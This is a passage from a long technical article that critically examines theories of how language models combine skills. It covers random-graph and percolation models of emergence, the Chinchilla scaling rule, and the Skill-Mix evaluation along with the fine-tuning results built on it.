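Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that if a model really can combine any four of a thousand skills, it must be generalizing. The theory is meant to show that models can do this. It bears on a dispute over whether language models are "stochastic parrots", a phrase that the linguist Emily Bender and her co-authors introduced in 2021 for systems that stitch together pieces of their training text without regard to meaning.

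Arora and Goyal call the general effect *slingshot generalization* and introduce it with a simpler thought experiment. Each text uses exactly one of S skills, and the D tokens of training text are divided equally among the skills. If the Chinchilla law holds for the mixture, the error on an average skill is proportional to 1/D^0.28. Text about the other skills therefore helps lower the error on each skill. A model of the same size trained only on the text for one skill would have D/S tokens, and its error would be S^0.28 times as large, or about 13 times as large with 10,000 skills.

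The scaling law can give a lower error than a classical estimate from learning theory, which puts the error after n examples at 1/√n. With 10 billion tokens and 100,000 skills, each skill has 100,000 tokens of its own, so the classical estimate is about 0.003. The scaling law, without its constants, gives about 0.0016. The two are consistent because the classical estimate assumes a learner that has no helpful bias and studies each skill in isolation. A network can reuse what it learned from one skill on the next, just as people usually find a sixth language easier to learn than a second.

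The factor of 13 also assumes that the same law, with the same exponent and constants, would describe a model trained on one skill alone. According to *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024), a study of how scaling laws change from one dataset to another, a law applies only to the distribution of text used to fit it. A narrow skill may be much easier or harder to learn than the average text. Slingshot generalization is a plausible interpretation of the scaling law, but the law alone does not determine how large the benefit is.

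### A check by direct counting

A simple count shows how much of the result comes from random graphs and how much from the definitions. Arora and Goyal do not make this count, but it uses only their definitions.

In the earlier example of a million texts with 50,000 failures, each failed text has eight links, so there are 400,000 failed links among 1,000 skills. The average skill has 400 failed links out of 8,000, an error rate of 5%. An opponent who chooses which 50,000 texts fail cannot change this average, because every text has exactly eight links.

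The same count works for combinations. A text that requires eight skills contains 28 pairs, so a million texts contain 28 million pairs, counting repeats. The failed texts contain 1.4 million of these, again 5%. Each text also contains exactly one set of eight, and 5% of those belong to failed texts. For combinations of every size up to k, the average error rate is θ. (The average weights each combination by how often it occurs.)

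Single skills and combinations are equally hard on average in any model, even before any increase in scale, because the theory includes no test of a skill in isolation. With k = 8, a test of irony and a test of a full set of eight skills both use texts that require eight skills. If a model applies each skill correctly 98% of the time, independently of the others, its measured competence is 85% on single skills, on pairs and on sets of eight. If the texts required only the skills being tested, the figures would be 98%, 96% and 85%.

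For the same reason, Liu and colleagues' finding that composite tasks mostly emerge after their components does not refute the theory. They tested the components separately, and combinations do lag behind in that ordinary sense of having a skill. Arora and Goyal's claim that skills and their combinations emerge at essentially the same rate depends on their special sense of having a skill.

Arora and Goyal warn against reasoning from averages. They give an equation in which k times the average loss per text equals the average failure rate per skill, and they call it incorrect, arguing that the failed texts may depend on the graph in unknown ways. The equation is wrong because of the factor k, however. Without that factor, the corresponding statement about failed texts holds for every possible set of failures, as the count shows. The random-graph argument addresses how the errors are spread,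 which can't be determined from an average.

The average alone still limits how widely error rates can spread across skills. By Markov's inequality, at most a share η of the skills can have an error rate above θ/η, because otherwise the average would exceed θ. Arora and Goyal use this reasoning in the slingshot thought experiment to show that at least half of the skills must have at most twice the average loss. In the worked example, θ/η is 0.05/0.2, or 0.25.

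For single skills, the theorem improves on Markov's inequality, lowering the figure from 0.25 to 0.165. For combinations, Markov's inequality gives lower figures than the method of joining texts. In the starting model, it gives 0.25 for pairs, sets of four and sets of eight, while joining texts gives 0.31, 0.56 and 0.98, respectively. After a tenfold increase in scale, Markov's inequality gives 0.125 for pairs and joining texts gives 0.165. After a thousandfold increase, the figures for sets of eight are 0.03 and 0.165, respectively.

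The rule that m doubles with every tenfold increase in scale therefore comes from the method of proof. By the theory's own definitions, a model that is competent at single skills on average is already equally competent at combinations on average, with no need for three more increases in scale. The count does not contradict Arora and Goyal, who describe their results as provable lower bounds and say that actual gains could be higher. But it does not support the popular reading of the theorem, in which a model first handles one skill, then two, then four.

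Random mixing protects single skills better than combinations. It spreads the harm of each failure over many skills, so an opponent cannot concentrate it on a few. But when k is eight, each text belongs to only one set of eight skills, so the failures can all fall on a few sets. A model could fail every text for one set in twenty and pass every other text, and its overall failure rate would still be 5%.

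### What carries the claim about unseen combinations

The definitions imply that a model does as well on combinations of skills as on single skills, on average, but they do not make θ small, so the model could do badly on both. The claim about unseen combinations is informative only if the loss is low on texts whose combinations did not appear in training, which is an empirical question.

Developers measure loss on held-out text. If there are 10,000 skills and each text draws eight of them at random, practically every held-out text requires a set of eight that never appears in the training text. A model that could handle only familiar sets would fail on almost all held-out texts, so its held-out loss would stay high however well it did in training. But in large training runs that pass over the text only once or a few times, held-out loss is almost the same as training loss, and both follow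 the scaling law. On this reading, the low held-out loss already shows that models generalize to new combinations, without any theorem about random graphs. Arora and Goyal themselves say that the scaling law drives the result.

But this interpretation depends on the assumption that text mixes skills at random. If ordinary text mostly repeats familiar combinations, a model may achieve low held-out loss mostly by predicting those. For example, football match reports require much the same skills every week, so a model could predict them well and lower its average loss without being able to combine skills in new ways. A scaling law for the whole corpus cannot show whether a model has this ability, because it averages the loss over familiar and unfamiliar combinations.

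Arora and Goyal's own illustration leaves the same doubt. They made 1,000 composite images, each with a handwritten digit in every quarter, and labelled each image with one of its four digits, chosen at random. They then trained a simple classifier on top of a vision model pretrained on other images. On new images, the classifier's four most likely labels matched all four digits about 92% of the time. Since any of the four digits could have been the label, the best prediction gives each an equal probability, which makes all four the most likely labels as a by-product.

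The test images contained handwriting that the classifier had not seen, but few new combinations of digits. There are only 210 ways to choose four different digits, and each has about a 91% chance of appearing at least once among 1,000 random images. The experiment shows that a model can learn to recognize a whole combination from labels that each name one part, but it provides little evidence about combinations absent from training.

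Experiments that keep some combinations out of training have given less encouraging results. *-CFQ* (2020) tested a compositional task with model size and training time held fixed, and found that more training data kept helping but generalizing to new combinations remained difficult at every amount of data. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025), the accuracy of vision models fell by 27% to 95% on combinations they had not seen. The models succeeded only when their training data was diverse enough, and they improved as they saw more distinct combinations.

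Arora and Goyal's theory assumes that combinations are missing from training only because there are too many of them, and that those that do appear are a random sample. In these experiments, the researchers removed particular combinations on purpose, so the test data came from a different distribution than the training data. A scaling law for held-out text does not predict how well a model will do on such a test.

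A more explicit model of learning makes it easier to see why a random sample may be enough. *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure* (Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies tasks made of T steps, with d possible operations at each step, giving d^T tasks in all. It proves that a suitable learner can generalize to all of them after training on about d·ln(100dT) tasks chosen at random. With ten operations and eight steps, there are 100 million tasks, and 90 training tasks are enough. So few are enough because the learner only needs to see each operation at least once at each step, rather than every combination, and random tasks cover all 80 of these cases quickly. The proof assumes that the learner gets unlimited examples of each training task and some demonstrations of each new one, and it allows a 2% chance of failure.

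Whether a real network behaves like the ideal learner depends on how it works out the answer. Abedsoltan and colleagues trained transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, on problems in which a secret rule picks two positions in a string of ten bits and the answer is whether those bits differ. Models that had to answer directly did only slightly better than chance on rules held out of training, no matter how many of the 45 possible rules they had trained on. Models that first wrote out the value of the first secret bit became nearly perfect on held-out rules as the number of training rules grew.

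The choice of training tasks also mattered. If an adversary selects them, a model can train on nearly all the combinations and still fail on the rest. For language, the result supports Arora and Goyal's emphasis on random mixing. It also gives a reason why a learner should succeed on new combinations, which their argument does not explain but takes from the scaling law.

### A gradual guarantee, limited to familiar kinds of text

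The random-graph argument gives no reason to expect a sudden jump in competence. In the table for k = 8, the limit on the error rate for single skills falls from 0.165 to 0.088, 0.046 and 0.024 as the model grows, and all the other columns fall just as steadily. A smaller θ always gives a lower limit, and a small change in θ changes the limit only slightly. A real model may still acquire a skill or a combination abruptly, since its errors can drop suddenly while staying below the limit.

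Arora and Goyal's proof uses random graphs because they spread links evenly. As the model improves, the number of links per text stays fixed at k, and only the set of texts the model fails on changes. The proof therefore doesn't use the sudden transitions that random graphs are known for, such as the abrupt disappearance of isolated nodes once there are enough links, although Quanta Magazine introduces the theory through them.

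The guarantee also covers only text from the distribution the model trained on. Even on that text, some skills and combinations may remain unlearned, and the model may misapply the others on a share of texts. Outside that distribution, the theorem sets no limit on errors. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) compared losses across many models and test sets and found that the choice of training data had the largest effect on how loss on one dataset translates into loss on another. Two models with the same training loss can therefore differ in how well they handle unfamiliar text.

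Finally, the theorem concerns answering questions about an existing text. Arora and Goyal list text generation and dialogue among the extensions they hope others will study, although Quanta Magazine describes larger models as becoming competent at generating text that requires two or four skills. A reader who can follow an ironic argument about physics cannot necessarily write one, and the theory does not show how the first ability would lead to the second.

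## Linked skills and abrupt thresholds

Arora and Goyal's guarantee improves gradually. Other theorists represent training on more text as adding links to a random graph, which changes abruptly at a particular density of links. Nayak and Varshney, as well as Liao and colleagues, developed this idea mathematically, without training any network. In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on an invented language and compared the transformers' progress with a similar graph model.

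### The giant component

In a random graph of skills, pairs of skills are linked at random, and each skill has c links on average. A component is a group of skills that can all reach one another along links. When c is below 1, every component is tiny, because each step outward from a skill reaches less than one new skill on average and the search soon ends. When c is above 1, a single *giant component* contains a fixed share of all the skills, however many there are. It appears at c = 1, which is called the percolation threshold.

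The size of this share, γ, follows from a short argument. A skill lies outside the giant component only if none of its links leads there. The number of links follows a Poisson distribution with mean c, and each link leads into the component with probability γ, so the chance that none does is exp(−cγ). That chance must equal 1 − γ, which gives

γ = 1 − exp(−cγ)

Zero always satisfies this equation, and a positive solution exists only when c is above 1. At c = 1.1 the giant component holds 18% of the skills, and at c = 2 it holds 80%. Just above the threshold the share is still close to zero, so it climbs steeply but does not jump. Physicists call this a continuous, or second-order, phase transition.

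### Learning as decoding

Before skills can form such a network, a model has to learn them. Liao and colleagues, like Nayak and Varshney, describe this learning with the mathematics of low-density parity-check codes, which protect messages against transmission errors. The sender adds checks to the message, each requiring a particular small set of bits to have an even sum. If some bits get lost, the receiver finds a check with only one missing bit and works out that bit's value. This may leave another check with only one missing bit, so the receiver can repeat the step. Decoding ends when the receiver has the whole message or when every unfinished check has at least two missing bits.

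In the theory of learning, texts play the part of the checks and unknown skills that of the missing bits. A learner acquires a skill from a text in which it already knows everything else. Let k be the average number of skills per text and t the number of training texts per skill. In a very large graph, Liao and colleagues find that the probability x of failing to understand a new text satisfies

x = 1 − exp(−k · exp(−kt(1 − x)))

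When the equation has several solutions, the largest one applies because the learner starts out knowing nothing. With k = 5, solving it numerically gives a failure rate of 98% at 2.4 texts per skill and 0.002% at 2.5. This drop is discontinuous, unlike the growth of the giant component. Below the threshold, the learner gains too little from the few single-skill texts to make other texts accessible. Just above it, each new skill makes more texts accessible, until the learner has acquired almost every skill.

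The threshold depends heavily on the learner. It is only about 0.6 texts per skill for a learner that can pick up two unfamiliar skills from the same text. Arora and Goyal assume far more texts than skills, so if that assumption is taken literally, a real model would pass either threshold early in training.

Liao and colleagues also link any two learned skills that occur in the same text. With five skills per text, a giant component of linked skills appears at the same point as the jump in learning. With an average of one skill per text, the learner acquires skills gradually, but the giant component appears only at about 1.5 texts per skill, because few texts connect one skill to another. Simulations of 100 random graphs agreed with the theory except when texts required only one or two skills on average. In those cases, the theory's assumption that the learner acquires skills independently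 does not hold.

### Deriving the Chinchilla rule

A threshold in the number of texts per skill does not explain why larger models gain abilities. To account for model size, Nayak and Varshney distinguish *concepts*, which a model learns directly from text, from skills, which it builds out of concepts. Their concepts correspond to Michaud and colleagues' quanta. Nayak and Varshney assume that the number of concepts a network can hold is proportional to its number of parameters, and that the number of texts is proportional to the number of training tokens. A fixed computing budget roughly fixes the product of parameters and tokens, and therefore the product of concepts and texts. The best way to divide the budget is the one that lets the network learn the most concepts.

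In their numerical illustration, a text contains six concepts on average, each concept takes 200,000 parameters, and each text has 800,000 tokens. Suppose the budget allows 100,000 concepts and a million texts, or ten texts per concept. Liao and colleagues' equation puts the threshold for six concepts per text at about 4.5 texts per concept, so the network learns nearly all 100,000 concepts. The same budget would also allow 140,000 concepts and 714,000 texts, or 5.1 texts per concept, and the network would again learn nearly all the concepts. With 160,000 concepts, the budget allows only 3.9 texts per concept, so the cascade fails and the network learns about 16,000 concepts.

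The best division of any compute budget therefore lies just above the threshold. Concepts and texts must grow in proportion, and so must parameters and tokens. A hundredfold increase in computing should go into ten times as many parameters and ten times as much text. Nayak and Varshney prove this equal growth, known as the Chinchilla rule, by ruling out the alternatives. If the ratio of texts to concepts keeps falling, the share of concepts learned falls to zero. If it keeps rising, the network already learns almost everything it can hold, and a slightly larger network trained on slightly less text would learn more.

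Measurements support equal growth of parameters and tokens. The exponents that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted imply that parameters should grow as computing to the power 0.45 and tokens as computing to the power 0.55. The refit by Besiroglu and colleagues gives 0.51 and 0.49. But in the derivation, equal growth follows almost directly from the assumptions that every concept takes a fixed number of parameters and needs a fixed number of texts. The proof also doesn't determine the ratio of tokens to parameters. In the example, 140,000 concepts correspond to 28 billion parameters and 570 billion tokens, which is close to the familiar 20 tokens per parameter, but that ratio comes from the constants that Nayak and Varshney set.

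The theory fits less well away from the optimum. It predicts that a learner with 160,000 concepts instead of 140,000 would know almost nine-tenths less. For a real network, the Chinchilla formula predicts that the corresponding change, from 28 to 32 billion parameters with the same computing budget, raises the loss by only 0.003 nats.

### Combining skills along a path

In Nayak and Varshney's hierarchy of skills, each concept contributes to one skill at every level. Two skills on the same level are linked if enough different pairs of their concepts occur together in training texts and the model has acquired the skills that both require from the level below. Advanced skills need more such pairs to be linked.

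They then assert that combining skills is transitive. If the training data contain enough texts that combine irony with physics, and enough that combine physics with long division, a model can combine irony with long division. By repeating this step, it can combine any two skills connected by a path of any length. A task that requires m skills succeeds if there is a path between every pair. These paths always exist when all m skills lie in the giant component, so the success rate for skills drawn at random is at least γ^m.

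| Links per skill (c) | Giant component (γ) | Two skills (γ²) | Five skills (γ⁵) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 18% | 3% | 0.02% |
| 1.5 | 58% | 34% | 7% |
| 2 | 80% | 63% | 32% |
| 3 | 94% | 88% | 74% |
| 4 | 98% | 96% | 90% |

Success on five skills starts rising at the same threshold as success on two, but stays close to zero for longer. The rise is still fairly gradual, whereas Nayak and Varshney's curves of accuracy against model size have a nearly vertical step.

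In a rough calculation, which they do not make, the abruptness of the step depends mainly on how many shared concept pairs a link requires. If one pair were enough, the number of links per skill would grow roughly in proportion to the amount of text, and going from c = 1 to c = 3 would take three times as much text. If there are 1,000 skills and a link requires 30 shared pairs, links are extremely rare until two skills share an average of about 16 pairs. From that point, 8% more text raises c from 1 to 3 and success on five skills from zero to 74%. The theory gives no way to measure, in real text, how many shared pairs a link requires.

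Accuracy on real benchmarks seldom jumps in a single step, and Nayak and Varshney attribute this to tests that mix questions requiring different levels of skill. Accuracy at each level jumps at its own threshold, and accuracy on the whole test is a weighted average of these steps. If the required levels cluster around a single value, the average is a smooth S-shaped curve. If they form separate groups, the curve has plateaus. In their example with 100 levels, 40% of questions require skills near level 20, 40% near level 60, and 20% near level 95, so accuracy plateaus at about 40% and again at about 80%.

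They conclude that a plateau may be a sign of further gains to come. In the example it is, because a larger model could answer the remaining fifth of the questions. On a real benchmark, accuracy might instead stall at 80% because the answer keys for the other questions are wrong. Matching the shape of a curve only weakly supports the theory, since a set of steps can be weighted to produce almost any rising curve. A stronger test would be to determine each question's level in advance and predict where the plateaus fall.

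### Transformers trained on an invented language

Lubana and colleagues built a language in which they could control the links directly. It has a simple grammar, 900 entities and 18,000 properties, divided equally among ten classes. In their English analogy, "man" and "lawyer" belong to a class of humans, who can be tall and can walk, while a telephone can do neither. The actual words are arbitrary labels, so a network has to learn the classes from the sentences alone. In training, each entity appears with only 270 of its class's 1,800 properties, or 15%. The other combinations are valid but never appear.

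The networks were tiny two-layer transformers. Each training step used 128 newly generated sentences, so more steps also meant more data. In four-fifths of the training examples, the task was to produce any valid sentence, which the study calls free generation. The rest were split equally between unscrambling sentences and writing a sentence that contained given words.

The networks learned the grammar within about 100 steps. At around 1,000 steps, they went from knowing almost nothing about which subjects can act on which objects to knowing this perfectly. Shortly afterwards, they suddenly improved at unscrambling sentences and at using given words. The loss on these tasks fell at the same time, so the jumps were not just due to all-or-nothing scoring. But the networks still matched entities with the correct descriptive properties only a little over 10% of the time, about the same as guessing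 among ten classes.

This last ability began to improve at around 10,000 steps, then rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of training time and reached 30% to 35%. Lubana and colleagues calculated that a network relying on memorised pairs could score about 15% at that stage, and 20% at best. They concluded that the networks had started to infer pairs they had never seen.

That conclusion would be more secure if the researchers had chosen the pairs, but in free generation the network produces its own. If a quarter of all sentences were descriptive, by the study's estimate, the network had trained on about 320,000 descriptive sentences by step 10,000, or some 350 per entity. A network that remembered all of them could have scored far above 20% by repeating only pairs it had seen, without inferring anything.

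### The predicted shift and its fit

To explain the late improvement, Lubana and colleagues treat entities and properties as the two sides of a bipartite graph. A link means an entity and a property have appeared in the same training sentence. If the network has been trained on sentences showing that men walk, that lawyers walk and that men can be tall, three links lead from "lawyer" to "tall". The network can infer that a lawyer can be tall even if no sentence has described one that way.

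Let E be the number of entities and K the number of properties, and suppose each possible link is present with probability p. An entity leads to about pK properties, and each of those leads to about pE other entities. As before, the group keeps growing if the product, p²EK, exceeds 1. The threshold is therefore p = 1/√(EK), or about √(EK) links. Since the number of links grows with training, the improvement should begin after a number of steps proportional to √K when E is fixed.

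Lubana and colleagues tested this prediction by raising the number of properties from 14,800 to 38,800, a factor of 2.6, which should delay the improvement by a factor of 1.6. When they divided each network's training time by the square root of the number of properties, the curves for free generation changed slope at approximately the same point. The same exponent, 0.5, also fitted when they doubled the number of entities or reduced the ten classes to two. The time needed to learn which subjects can act on which objects did not shift, as expected, because that rule does not involve descriptive properties.

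The match was poorer for unscrambling descriptive sentences. The onset of that ability shifted as K to the power 1.5, a delay by a factor of about 4.2 over the same range, and the study does not explain this exponent. An earlier version, *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024), reports more of the variation, including an exponent of 2.0 for unscrambling with 1,800 entities. When the researchers located the change of slope with a fitted curve instead of lining up the graphs, they obtained 1.4 in the original setting, which confirms the discrepancy. They had no comparable automatic method for free generation, so they could judge the agreement with 0.5 only by how well the rescaled curves lined up. For one measure, exponents between 0.5 and 1.0 aligned the curves reasonably well.

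The study tests how far the threshold moves, but its figures also allow a check of the threshold's absolute position. With 900 entities and 18,000 properties, √(EK) is about 4,000 links. If 32 of the 128 sentences at each step are descriptive, the network receives that many pairs within about 130 steps, but the improvement began at around step 10,000.

The delay could mean that a network needs to see a pair several times before it learns the link. The study assumes at least four times when it estimates what memorisation could achieve. Under that assumption, the number of learned links reaches 4,000 after roughly 7,300 steps, which is much closer to the observed time. But the threshold then moves approximately as K to the power 0.85, because the same pair is less likely to come up four times when there are more properties. The simple version of the model therefore predicts the shift well and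 the timing badly, while the version with repeated examples does the reverse. Measurements over a much wider range of K would help to distinguish the two versions, since over the range tested the simple one implies a delay by a factor of 1.6 and the other a factor of 2.3.

The percolation model also does not explain the sharpest jump in the experiment. At around 1,000 steps, regardless of K, the networks went from almost no command of subjects and objects to perfect command. Percolation concerns the later, gentler change of slope. Because every network was the same size, the experiment shows thresholds in the amount of training data but offers no direct evidence of thresholds in model size.

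### Whether a path is enough

In the invented language, classes share no properties, so every path stays within one class, and a path between an entity and a property proves that they go together. In natural language, classes do share properties. Both a lawyer and a telephone can be busy, and a telephone can be cordless, so a path connects "lawyer" to "cordless". With enough shared words like "busy", the giant component would contain nearly the whole vocabulary, and a learner that treated every path as proof would accept nonsensical combinations such as "cordless lawyer".

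Nayak and Varshney's links raise a different problem. Each link represents practice in using two skills together, and that practice may not carry over from one pair to another. A student who has written ironic essays about physics and used long division in physics problems may still be unable to write an ironic account of a long division. Nayak and Varshney do not explain how physics, the skill common to both pairs, would help.

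The assumption is harder to meet on longer paths. In a random graph of 1,000 skills with an average of two links each, the path between two skills in the giant component typically has about ten links. If a model could carry an ability across each link with a probability of 90%, it would succeed over ten links only 35% of the time. Suppose instead that a model can combine two skills only if they have a partner in common. Half of all pairs can then be combined only when skills have an average of about 26 links each, and the share of combinable pairs does not jump at the threshold of c = 1. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that their correspondence with percolation is exact only for a learner that can follow paths of any length.

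A path between skills may also be unnecessary, since the learner in Abedsoltan and colleagues' theory does not need a chain of examples connecting one operation to another. If a model learns skills in a form it can reuse anywhere, it can combine two of them even if the training texts don't connect them.

Nayak and Varshney later dropped the requirement that skills occur together in the training texts, in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025). They report that under the old rule, accuracy sometimes improved when a fixed computing budget moved away from the Chinchilla ratio, contrary to what happens in real networks. This was possible because, in the old formula, more text creates more links even if the network is too small to benefit. In the new version, a language model acquires a skill once it has learned enough of the associated concepts, and it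 can combine two acquired skills directly if it also has their prerequisites. The thresholds and plateaus remain, but they no longer depend on which skills the training texts combine.

Ellis-Mohr and colleagues also describe how a model might combine skills while it works on a problem. The model has to apply the required skills in the right order, and each step of its written reasoning has some probability of completing the next skill. If that probability is one half and the task requires five skills, a model limited to five steps succeeds 3% of the time. With ten steps it succeeds 62% of the time, and with twenty, 99%. This part of the work is also mathematical, and its simplest case assumes that a failed step never erases earlier progress. Under that assumption, a longer chain of reasoning can steeply increase ability without further training.

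## Can language models combine skills they have not seen combined?

Arora and Goyal's theory implies that a large enough model can handle combinations of skills that never occurred together in its training text. Researchers have tested this by asking models to write short texts that display several randomly chosen skills, and by teaching models invented operations one at a time and checking whether the models could chain them. The writing tests use ordinary language, but outsiders rarely know what a model saw in training, so they can rarely be sure that a combination is new to it. Invented operations remove much of that doubt, but the task is artificial.

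### Writing with randomly chosen skills

*Skill-Mix*, the evaluation that Arora, Goyal and colleagues built in 2023, uses 101 skills and 100 topics. The skills come from Wikipedia and from textbooks on subjects such as logic, rhetoric and theory of mind (reasoning about what other people think). They include metaphor, the red herring, self-serving bias and modus ponens (inferring "Q" from "if P then Q" and "P"). The team left out skills that appear in almost any text, combine badly with others or are hard even for people to recognize. The topics, such as sewing, duelling and beekeeping, are familiar to models but rare enough that few training texts should combine one of them with a given set of skills. The team published only ten skills and ten topics to discourage developers from training models for the test.

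For each question, the evaluators draw k skills and one topic at random. They give the model a definition and an example of each skill, ask it to illustrate all k skills in a text of at most k − 1 sentences, and then let it revise its answer. In one example with four skills, GPT-4 wrote a duellist's boast. The duellist calls the fight a "dance with steel" (metaphor) and says his victory is as certain as the fall of an object (everyday physics). He says he must be nimble because most duellists of his reputation are (a statistical syllogism), and that only uneven ground could make him lose (self-serving bias). The task is hard for people too, and the researchers took more than seven minutes on average to write a text with four skills.

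Another language model, or a second copy of the same one, then grades the text. It gives one point for each skill and one each for keeping to the topic, making sense and staying within the length limit, for a maximum of k + 3. The model under test writes three texts for each combination, and the combination counts as a success if any of them gets the maximum. The table shows the share of successes with GPT-4 as the grader. The team tested every model on up to four skills, but skipped five and six skills for a model that had already scored below 5% with fewer.

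| Model | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills | 6 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 5% | 0% | 0% | – | – |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 22% | 5% | 2% | – | – |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 28% | 2% | 0% | – | – |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 53% | 20% | 8% | 4% | – |
| GPT-4 | 94% | 68% | 52% | 36% | 29% |
| GPT-4, no credit for a skill that the text names | 91% | 63% | 45% | 24% | 19% |
| GPT-4, also without the 17 most common skills | 95% | 66% | 48% | 12% | 8% |

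GPT-4 scored far higher than every other model. But because the score counts the best of three attempts, 29% on six skills could mean that a single text succeeds only 10% of the time.

These scores come from 2023 models, so they do not show where the limit lies for current ones. Small models improved quickly. *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (Zhao, Kaur and colleagues, 2024) reports that, when skills mentioned by name earned no credit, the first release of Mistral's 7-billion-parameter chat model succeeded on 4% of skill pairs and its successor on 35%. To appear on the *Skill-Mix* leaderboard, developers must give the team access to a model's weights, which companies with closed models are unlikely to do.

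### How far to trust the grades

To check the automatic grading, five researchers in natural language processing graded five of GPT-4's texts, each with four skills, for a total of 35 points. GPT-4's marks differed from the average human mark by 0.257 of a point, about as much as the human marks varied among themselves (a standard deviation of 0.261). The sample is tiny, and the result shows that human judgement is noisy as much as it shows that GPT-4 grades well. The humans were also stricter about whether a text made sense, a point that the machine graders awarded more than 90% of the time.

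Scores depend heavily on the grader and also vary between studies, so the ranking of models is more reliable than any single percentage. LLaMA-2 70B passed 90% of pairs when it graded its own texts, but only 28% when GPT-4 graded them. With GPT-4 grading and no credit for skills the text mentioned by name, LLaMA-2 13B succeeded on 13% of pairs in the original study and 24% in Zhao and colleagues' study.

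Arora argued in his talk that the test is fair to models of every size because all the skills are on Wikipedia, so every model knows them. However, Zhao and colleagues found that LLaMA-2 13B could illustrate a single skill in a sentence only 46% of the time. If it succeeded on each skill independently at that rate, it would succeed on 21% of pairs, close to the 24% they measured. A weak model may therefore score low because it has a poor command of the separate skills rather than because it can't combine them.

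### Whether the combinations were new

The *Skill-Mix* team also tried to show that GPT-4 must have produced combinations absent from its training text. Let p be the average share of short texts that display a given skill, t the share that concern a given topic, and L the number of sentences in the training text. If skills and topics occur independently, the expected number of training texts with a particular set of k skills and a particular topic is at most

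p^k · t · L

GPT-4's training text is secret, so the team used RedPajama, a public collection of 1.2 trillion tokens, instead. They had GPT-4 look for skills and topics in thousands of three-sentence samples. After leaving out the 17 most common skills, they estimated that p was at most 0.0144, t at most 0.0022, and L at most 50 billion. With these values, the formula implies that at most about 7% of the five-skill combinations and 0.1% of the six-skill ones could have appeared in the collection.

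GPT-4 succeeded on 12% of these combinations with five skills and 8% with six. Even if it succeeded on every five-skill combination that had appeared in training, more than a third of its five-skill successes would have to be on new combinations. With six skills, nearly all of its successes would have to be on new combinations.

The result for five skills is fragile. Only about 39 of 100 random sets of five contain none of the 17 common skills. If the team filtered its original sample, as its description suggests, GPT-4's score of 12% represents about five successes, too few to distinguish reliably from 7%. The limit also rises with the size of the training text. Zhao and colleagues give 11% for two trillion tokens, and it would be 85% for 15 trillion. The samples had three sentences, but an answer with five skills may have four. If longer texts contain proportionally more skills, the limit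 becomes about 29%, well above GPT-4's score.

The result for six skills is more robust. Allowing for longer texts raises the limit to about 2%, and assuming a training text of 15 trillion tokens raises it to about 1%. GPT-4's 8% is above both limits, but below the 26% that results from making both changes. The calculation also assumes that skills occur independently, which may not hold because the team could check it only for pairs. If certain skills tend to occur together, more of the combinations will have appeared in training.

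Most of the novelty in this calculation comes from the topic. Without the factor t, the same upper limits allow each set of five skills to appear about 31 times in RedPajama, and nearly half of the sets of six to appear once. The calculation supports the claim that GPT-4 wrote about beekeeping with a set of skills that no training text had applied to beekeeping. It does not show that the set of skills itself was new, which is the subject of Arora and Goyal's argument about unseen combinations. One could count knowledge of beekeeping as another skill, but then the test shows only the narrower ability to apply a familiar set of skills to an unfamiliar subject.

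### Displaying skills and using them together

A text can display four skills without making them work together. In the duelling example, the metaphor and the appeal to physics share a sentence, but the statistical syllogism and the self-serving bias each have their own sentence. A writer could have added either of those last without changing the rest. The limit of k − 1 sentences guarantees only that at least two skills share a sentence, and even those can be in separate clauses.

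Still, the test requires some coordination, because the parts must fit one topic and make sense together. The model has to find a situation that suits all the skills, and each added skill narrows the choice. In a proof, by contrast, a mistake in one step spoils the next, and the order of steps matters. For example, doubling a number and then adding one gives a different result from adding one and then doubling, although both use the same two skills. Neither *Skill-Mix* nor the skill graph represents this difference, since both treat a combination as an unordered set.

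The test also covers writing, whereas Arora and Goyal's theorem covers answering questions about a text. The prompt lists the skills to use, but a person reading an unfamiliar argument or a model solving a new mathematical problem has to work out which skills apply. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) identified this as a crucial step when models are given examples of simple tasks and then a composite one. The model has to recognize that the task is composite and match each skill to the right part of it.

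### Teaching models to combine skills by example

Zhao and colleagues asked whether small models could learn to combine skills from a modest number of examples. They split the 101 skills by type, using 53 literary and rhetorical skills for training and holding out the other 48, such as logic, theory of mind and everyday physics. GPT-4 wrote texts with one, two or three skills, and the team kept the 13,957 that earned full marks. They then took two finished models and continued training them on these texts, which is called fine-tuning. The next table shows how well the models combined held-out skills, as graded by GPT-4.

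| Model and fine-tuning texts | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 13B, none | 28% | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| – single skills only | 43% | 5% | 1% | 0% |
| – up to two skills | 75% | 25% | 5% | 2% |
| – up to three skills | 78% | 37% | 9% | 2% |
| Mistral 7B, none | 48% | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| – single skills only | 64% | 20% | 5% | 4% |
| – up to two skills | 85% | 37% | 17% | 10% |
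| – up to three skills | 86% | 49% | 26% | 13% |

Both models got better at combining four skills, although no fine-tuning text combined more than three. The single-skill rows are a control. Fine-tuning on single-skill texts raised LLaMA's success on single held-out skills from 46% to 87% but hardly changed its success on sets of three, so most of the later gain must come from something other than better knowledge of each skill. Mistral gained more from the single-skill texts, perhaps because it was already better at combining skills.

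Although the abstract describes the held-out skills as previously unseen, the single-skill texts covered all 101 skills, because Zhao and colleagues wanted to be sure that the models knew each one. No fine-tuning text combined a held-out skill with any other. The experiment thus tests whether practice in combining some skills, such as metaphors and rhetorical questions, helps a model combine others that it has practised only separately, such as modus ponens and everyday physics.

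LLaMA also learned more from texts that combined more skills. One version trained on about 10,000 texts with one or two skills each, and another trained on 8,000 texts, some of which had three. When asked to combine four skills drawn from the full list, the first version succeeded 1% of the time and the second 11%. This fits Arora and Goyal's expectation that models learn more from complex text, although their argument concerns pretraining and holds the model's failure rate fixed.

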